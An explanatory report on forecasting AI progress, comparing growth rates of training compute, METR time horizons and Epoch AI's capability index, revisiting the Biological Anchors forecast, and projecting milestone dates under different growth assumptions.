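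Forecasters therefore need to keep several growth rates apart. The table measures capacity by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip, so it accounts for faster chips as well as a larger number of them:

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5x a year | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | about 4x a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| World's total AI computing capacity | about 3x | 2025 |
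| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5x a year | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3x a year | since August 2024 |

The compute used in a laboratory's largest training run equals the industry's total compute multiplied by the laboratory's share of that total and by the run's share of the laboratory's compute. If the industry's compute grows 3x a year and the laboratory's share grows by a third each year, the laboratory's compute grows 4x a year. If the run's share also grows by a quarter each year, the run's compute grows 5x a year. Neither share can exceed 100%, so training runs can outgrow the industry only for a limited time.

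How long training runs can keep growing faster than a laboratory's total computing capacity depends on the gap between the two growth rates. Suppose a laboratory's largest run now uses a tenth of its capacity. If runs grow 5x a year and capacity grows 4x, the largest run would use all of the capacity in about ten years. If capacity grows only 2.2x a year, this would take less than three years.

The growth rate of industry capacity has also changed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5x a year from 2024. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's earlier findings, gives a rate of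 3.3x a year since 2022. That period includes the 2023 surge, which probably explains much of the difference. Ten-year projections at 3.3x and 2.5x a year differ by a factor of 16.

### The case for a slowdown

The most specific argument for slower growth is that each expansion takes longer than the last. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI expects them to expand in smaller steps and look at the returns from each before paying for the next. A laboratory can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, and an advanced chip factory takes four to five.

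Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute stock adds about a year to the lead time. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending on compute was growing about 2.2x a year. A constant-rate projection gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035. The value of the stock would then grow by an average of only about 1.6x a year.

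Epoch AI's argument for a delay is more convincing than its estimate of the delay's length. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so adding a single year for each step would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets to 2035 because it lets the delays accumulate. Elsewhere in the article, it estimates a delay of eight months per step and treats four months as plausible. Construction can also be unusually fast, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

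This argument applies to the compute stock. The compute used in training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of the stock. But Epoch AI has argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. It estimates that frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three factors: the number of chips rose 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Training time has recently grown about 1.4x a year. If it stopped growing, 5x annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

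Power and construction can also slow growth for a while. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But in posts included in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no site will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2. That would be only slightly below the seven-month trend, which gives about five million by then. A forecaster in mid-2027 could easily mistake the gap between large projects for a lasting slowdown.

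Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Chip makers can expand both, but not instantly.

Cost is the firmest limit on this growth over ten years. Epoch AI's trends page estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year and that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If that growth continued, one training run would cost $1 trillion by about 2031 and $140 trillion by 2035, which is more than the world economy now produces in a year. Building data centers is already straining company finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

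### The case for continued growth

Spending plans do not yet show a sharp slowdown. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 and a faster increase than the 2.2x a year in the lead-time argument. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, compared with 3x before. Computing capacity would grow faster than power capacity because of more efficient chips.

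Suppliers are also still expanding. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the doubling suggests that the industry has not run out of capacity.

The leading laboratories also have room to take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If those two started at 20% and their computing capacity grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, their share would reach 80% in about five years. They could therefore outgrow the industry for several years, as long as they could pay for it.

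After that, the industry itself would have to grow faster. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4x growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so it could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. On its trends page, Epoch AI still expects current trends to continue through 2030, which is compatible with a slowdown afterwards.

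A slowdown within ten years is therefore very likely, but its date is uncertain. If training runs grow 5x a year for three more years and then slow to the industry's current 2.5x, a ten-year projection at 5x will be 128 times too high, or 32 times too high if the slowdown comes after five years.

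## Changes in the growth rate of measured AI capability

Many forecasts are about what AI models can do, which is harder to plot on a log chart than training compute because capability has no natural unit. Two prominent measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but the size, date and cause of the change are uncertain.

### Why raw benchmark scores cannot be extended

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, GPT-4 scored about 1% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 73% in December 2024. The top score therefore grew roughly 11x a year between those two results. Projecting it forward at that rate gives about 345% for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 91%.

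Growth rates calculated from low scores are also unreliable. A score of 1% may come from one or two lucky answers, and another lucky answer could raise it by half.

A curve that levels off at 100% would avoid forecasts of impossible scores, but its shape would mostly reflect the test's maximum score. Scores rise more slowly near the top because few questions are left, whether or not the models are improving more slowly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so several in succession would saturate during a ten-year forecast.

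### Two measures that get round the cap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The benchmarks cover different ranges of capability, and results from models tested on more than one make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. For example, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 1% on the harder OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

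Epoch AI does this by fitting one formula to all the results at once:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score substantially. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If some gain in capability then raises the score to 73%, a second gain of the same size raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. The score therefore rises more slowly as it approaches its cap, even if capability keeps rising at the same pace.

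On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The ECI therefore behaves like a log scale, so a forecaster who extends a straight line on it assumes a constant growth rate.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate as a function of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

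METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI model can work on its own. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

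A time horizon in minutes has no upper limit, so a log-linear projection of it is possible, but in practice METR can only measure time horizons within the range of its tasks.

### Growth can look constant on one scale and not on another

The table shows three models that each set a record on both measures. The last two rows are growth rates calculated from the rows above.

| | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since GPT-4 | ECI |
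|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 0 | 126.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 | 5.1 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 | 5.9 | 150.0 |
| Growth per year, GPT-4 to o3 | 56 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Growth per year, o3 to GPT-5 | 301 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

Progress after o3 was more than five times as fast as before when measured in minutes, slightly faster when measured in doublings, and slightly slower on the ECI. Three models are far too few to detect a real change in the rate, but the measured change depends heavily on the scale.

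Growth rates are easier to define for population or training compute than for AI capability, because people and arithmetic operations can be counted and "four times as much" has a clear meaning. Capability has no established unit, and there is a good case that no scale for it is more correct than the others. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order still ranks the later ones as better, but it can turn a straight line into a curve or remove a bend.

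Minutes are an especially odd scale for capability. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 293 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Taking logarithms gives more believable steps, but the resulting scale isn't necessarily the true one. The time people need for a task seems to rise roughly exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability could produce exponential growth in time horizon. Human times also depend on who does the task. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on some tasks taken from METR's code.

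The spacing of ECI scores also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the same logistic shape fits every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit about as well but space the models differently. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of them mostly shows which models are better rather than by how much.

The best economic defence of time horizons is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much for certain jobs. This is a reasonable argument for projecting time horizons when forecasting the length of tasks AI can do, but it doesn't show that intelligence, or the value of AI in general, doubles at the same rate.

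The projected date for a level that no model has reached depends on the scale used to measure capability, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. The date on which a model passes a given level is the same on every scale.

### The doubling time of METR's time horizon

METR's original March 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the later figures, METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. This was speculative because only six data points supported it.

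In January 2026, METR released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The brackets give 95% intervals where METR published intervals:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
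| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on when the estimation window starts. Ten-year projections using doubling times of 196 and 89 days would differ by a factor of more than five million. The later windows also contain fewer models. METR re-estimated only 14 models with the new tasks, and 11 of those had set records.

Some of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks. With the new task set, METR's time horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The old estimates imply a doubling time of about 188 days between those two models, and the new ones about 148 days, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

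The agreement at 196 days over the full period is also weaker evidence than it appears, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and instead combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. The combined series was slightly less straight than the old one. That could reflect a real change in the growth rate, but lowering the estimates for GPT-4 without changing those for the older models would have a similar effect.

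Individual estimates are also imprecise. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR defends the exponential curve because it fit AI models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and early data barely determine the curve's ceiling. These arguments support exponential growth over the whole period, but not necessarily a constant rate within it.

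On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. At a doubling time of 89 days, that difference equals about 11 days of progress, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The range of the tasks is a more serious limit. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. From there, the trend would pass 16 hours in 37 days with a doubling time of 89 days, or in 82 days with a doubling time of 196 days. In either case, the best models would have passed the reliable range by about the end of April 2026, so these tasks cannot show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since then.

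### The faster rise of the ECI

The ECI covers a shorter period but does not depend on one set of tasks. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024.

A later analysis separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models instead of choosing a break date. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

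These results could reflect either a single trend whose growth rate changed in April 2024 or two groups of models with different trends. If there are two groups, there is also a level shift between them. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best non-reasoning model released the same month, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. At 6 points a year, that gap equals about eight months of progress.

The non-reasoning models did not improve at a steady rate. Their best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year over the whole period does not show this acceleration. Because the non-reasoning models also began improving faster, the switch to reasoning models may not fully explain the faster growth in measured capability.

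The slow start may partly reflect how exceptional GPT-4 was for its time. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true capability was near the bottom of that range, much of the apparent acceleration among non-reasoning models disappears.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted later data, instead of how closely they fitted past data. It used four measures of capability:

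- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. METR's series was already in logarithms, so the "global linear" curve fitted to it is an ordinary log-linear projection.

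| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Constant within each group, with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | Constant, or with one break if the BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
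| Exponential | Grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, starting with at least four or five points, and scored its predictions for later models. It then added one more model to the window, refitted all the curves and repeated the scoring. The first windows ended in January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML.

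Epoch AI measured the typical error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the end of the window. It decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their six-month errors, because a shorter period would hardly be a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data for scoring.

To reduce the effect of irregular releases, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only record-setting models, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one by repeating the current record and the other by drawing a line from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

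The evidence for acceleration was strong for the ECI, METR's time horizon and the maths index. Across these three measures, the reasoning split did best. It gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several curves with a continuously rising rate also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

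WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused on performance under these limits, which may be why progress did not speed up. But the data include only about a year of models from before the first reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

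The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where a good answer is harder to check.

The comparison is much better evidence of a past change than a close fit would be, but it does not show that forecasters could have predicted the acceleration. Nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a trend line for reasoning models, because none had been released, and the split became an obvious choice only after the change had happened.

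Six months is also too short to distinguish growth curves that diverge widely in later years. Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, and that this rate increases by 2 points every year. The increase in the rate adds only a quarter of a point to the forecast after six months, while the error in a single model's score is about 3 points either way, but it adds 100 points after ten years.

Epoch AI also checked how easily the ranking could change. It dropped one model at a time, or one-tenth of the daily values, and kept every curve that outranked the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

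### Why the cause is hard to name

A precise break date would narrow down the possible causes. For METR's series, a line with one bend has a better BIC than a straight line, and the best-fitting bend is in early 2024. Removing a random fifth of the record-setting models and fitting the line again, a few thousand times over, shows how much that date depends on individual models:

| Percentile of the estimated dates | Break date |
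|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 (start of January 2023) |
| 25th | 2024.14 (late February 2024) |
| 50th | 2024.31 (late April 2024) |
| 75th | 2024.35 (early May 2024) |
| 95th | 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) |

Half of the estimates fall within a span of about eleven weeks, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is more than 16 months. The sharp cutoff in May 2024 may reflect where the data points are, since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, so it does not necessarily rule out later dates. The resampling also understates the uncertainty because it reuses the same models and tasks. Epoch AI's October 2024 date for METR's series is outside the range.

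The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, about four months after the latest dates in the table. If the acceleration began in the spring, something else must have started it. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in earlier models, for example, or improved their training data. If the acceleration began in October, the release of reasoning models fits the timing well.

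Epoch AI points out that the label "reasoning" covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. If the break date is uncertain by a year or more, forecasters cannot use it to separate the effects of these changes. This matters for forecasting because the effects could end at different times. Developers can increase the share of compute they devote to reinforcement learning only until it takes up most of their compute, whereas better training methods might keep coming.

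The benchmarks may explain part of the acceleration. Many of those released since 2024 cover maths, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also tend to separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks in the ECI.

On tasks with many steps, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can produce a much larger improvement in the completion rate. A model that gets 95% of single steps right completes 36% of tasks that need 20 steps in a row. Raising its per-step accuracy by 2.5 points, to 97.5%, raises its completion rate on those tasks to 60%.

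METR's test also combines short tasks with longer ones. Roughly the easiest quarter are short, single-step software tasks, and most of the others are longer. The time horizon began to grow faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. The ECI and METR's series may therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 partly because both moved to harder, multi-step tests at that time.

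This explanation is plausible but unproven. Epoch AI's formula estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for sharper tests if the logistic shape is right for all of them. WeirdML, the one measure that did not accelerate, is a single benchmark without such a join, but it also has the least data from before the change. Progress on programming and maths tests probably sped up in 2024, but part of the measured increase may come from the tests themselves.

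### How short-range projections have fared

When METR introduced its measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. At a constant doubling time of 196 days, the projected time horizon for November 2025 is 147 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 289 minutes on the same tasks, about twice the projection. The tentative rate of one doubling every three to five months gives a range of 194 to 448 minutes, which includes METR's estimate.

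Even so, the forecast error did not clearly show that the growth rate had changed. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes the slower projection. In January 2026, METR still described the growth it had measured over 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

A projection of the ECI was more accurate. The best score in December 2025 was 155.1, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Adding 15 points a year gives 162.5 for early June 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic released then. The old rate of 8 points a year gives 159.0, just below the model's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Six months of new data are therefore barely enough to distinguish the two rates, even though one is almost twice the other.

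Forecasts of a slowdown are harder to score. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in time horizons at about 10x a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The ECI showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026, but one could still occur by the end of 2027. METR's current tasks can't be used to check the prediction because they are too easy for the best models.

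## Dates projected from AI growth trends

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster chooses a threshold, counts the doublings between it and the latest value, and multiplies by the doubling time:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold / latest value)

METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. The table projects both, along with a 40-hour week, using the doubling times that METR (2026) measured over three different periods:

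| Doubling time | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (since 2019) | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates projected at the fastest and slowest rates differ by 13 months for tasks that take a working month and by 26 months for tasks that take a working year. Two of the projected dates for tasks that take a working week have already passed, but nobody can check them with METR's current tasks, which are unreliable above 16 hours. METR also warns that it may measure a model long after its release or skip it entirely.

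METR calculated the doubling times in January, before its March 2026 correction, but the 12-hour starting value is a corrected figure. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and using the lower value makes every date in the table three to eight weeks later. Corrected doubling times would probably be slightly longer too, because the correction lowered the estimates for recent models. As a rough check, growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 is one doubling every 138 days, close to the middle row.

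Uncertainty about the starting value affects the projected date more than the correction does. The news site Aigazine reported that METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 6 hours to nearly 98 hours. With a 131-day doubling time, the time horizon would reach one working month between May 2026 and October 2027, depending on where in that interval the starting value lies.

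The projected dates are later if the required success rate is higher. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 can do tasks of only about one hour with 80% reliability. Getting from one hour to a working month takes 7.4 doublings, the same as getting from 12 hours to a working year. If the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at the same rate, a model will reach one month at 80% reliability on the dates in the last column, 10 to 23 months after it does so at 50%.

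### The Biological Anchors forecast

Long before METR's measure existed, forecasters used computing trends to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people, would arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the human brain performs. In 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

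The most influential forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra first estimated how much computation the brain does, and then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. Her other "anchors" included the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. She then weighted and combined the anchors.

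Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much training. The date depended on their spending, the compute each dollar buys, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is the product of the three.

Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, and many forecasters now expect AGI before then.

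Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the difference to algorithmic progress. It uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates in earlier forecasts with newer estimates from Epoch AI. In the newer estimates, effective compute grows 10.7x a year, with 3.6x from training compute and 3.0x from algorithms. Cotra had assumed only about 1.3x a year from algorithms. Her projections of spending and computing prices were fairly accurate, but she left out the growing length of training runs.

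The 3.0x for algorithms agrees with the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects: 2.8x a year from Epoch AI (a halving of the required compute every 8 months), about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3x from Gundlach and colleagues. The 3.6x for training compute looks low compared with the 5x a year that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. Crox also drew on companies' plans for the next few years, which may explain part of the difference.

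Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6x as the total yearly growth in effective compute that the earlier forecasters expected. This may be a slip, since 3.6x is also the newer estimate for training compute alone. A later model by Tom Davidson, built on Cotra's work, originally had effective compute growing about 2.5x a year. Cotra's date also suggests a lower figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast put AGI twelve orders of magnitude away, which would take 22 years at 3.6x a year and 32 years at 2.4x. Only the slower rate gives a date near 2052. This is a rough check, since she combined several anchors and did not assume constant growth in spending.

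The main conclusion holds with either figure. On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for 77% of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x, and 56% of the gap between 2.4x and 10.7x. Even with every other input correct, assuming 1.3x instead of 3.0x for algorithmic progress would make a ten-year projection of effective compute too low by a factor of about 4,300.

### A misjudged rate or a changed one?

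Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of six image-recognition models. By 2019, the best of them needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet did in 2012 to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7x efficiency gain per year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

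Her adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x caused about 30% of the error in this input, measured on the log scale. The rest came from the evidence. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

This error came mostly from misjudging the rate at the start. Epoch AI's estimate of a halving every 8 months covers language models from 2012 to 2023, so much of the faster progress had happened before Cotra published her forecast. Astral Codex Ten identifies two real trend breaks in AI. The first, in training compute around 2010, was already in her data. The second, in time horizons in 2024, came after her forecast but affected a measure she did not use.

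Better data on language models could have corrected the algorithmic input in 2020, but could not have shown that the rate would later change. Only a wider range of future rates could have allowed for that change.

Varying the inputs within the published evidence would not have been enough in Cotra's case. Another source she considered suggested that algorithms halved the compute needed every 13 to 36 months in six fields, an improvement of at most 1.9x a year. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn reviewed the forecast and argued that it was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

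Davidson dropped the assumption of steady growth in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In his model, AI increasingly helps with research into algorithms and hardware, which speeds up progress. This brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Crox later updated a version of the model that gave a date of about 2040. Updating only the growth rates moved the date to late 2034. He also cut the effective compute assumed to be needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000, based on his estimate that AI models could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together, the two changes moved the date to about 2030, so faster growth accounts for only about half of the revision.

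The new date may be wrong. Researchers can compare Cotra's projections with growth in compute and algorithms since 2020, but no one can yet check her estimate of how much effective compute AGI requires, or Crox's lower one.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Dates based on METR's time horizon also depend on inputs such as compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect of slower growth in compute. In this analysis, an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, although new ideas may become harder to find. Because experiments also need compute, slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress as well.

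Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations: from 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the model implies

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon increases when effective compute increases by 1%, and r is the long-run ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in experimental compute. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for γ and an outside estimate of 0.95 for r, the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute grows 4x a year, the time horizon then grows 3.4x a year. Halving the growth rate of compute on a log scale also halves that of the time horizon.

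Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their model, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

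A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 196 days until the start of 2028, then every 392 days. It reaches a working month in April 2028, less than two months later than projected at the constant rate, and a working year in February 2032, about two years later than projected.

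Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The language models within each family differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how efficiently developers divided compute between model size and training data raised this to 95%.

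That is weak support for a ten-year forecast. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the relationship flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The historical correlation adds little support, because any two series that grow steadily over the same years will correlate closely.

Another weakness is that algorithmic progress in the model depends on compute but not on researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This check did not include AI systems doing the research, and the main model explicitly rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without more compute.

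The newer METR data also conflict with the assumption of constant growth. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 131 days raises the growth rate by 50%, and shortening it to 89 days raises the rate by 120%. For the formula to hold, compute growth would have had to rise by the same percentages, but Epoch AI's data on frontier training runs show no such increase. Developers may have found a more efficient way to use compute, at least for a while. The model can still show which dates a slowdown would delay most, but the exact delays depend heavily on its assumptions and on a spending forecast from 2025.

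### Will the faster rate since 2024 last?

Forecasters disagree about what will follow the acceleration of 2024. It may mark a lasting new rate, a temporary burst, or an early stage of growth that will keep getting faster. The table gives an illustrative version of each position, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days:

| Assumption | Time horizon at the end of 2027 | Time horizon at the end of 2028 |
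|---|---|---|
| The doubling time stays at 131 days | 470 hours (2.8 working months) | 3,300 hours (1.6 working years) |
| It returns to 196 days at the start of 2027 | 250 hours (1.5 working months) | 910 hours (5.4 working months) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 1,700 hours (10 working months) | 650,000 hours (over 300 working years) |

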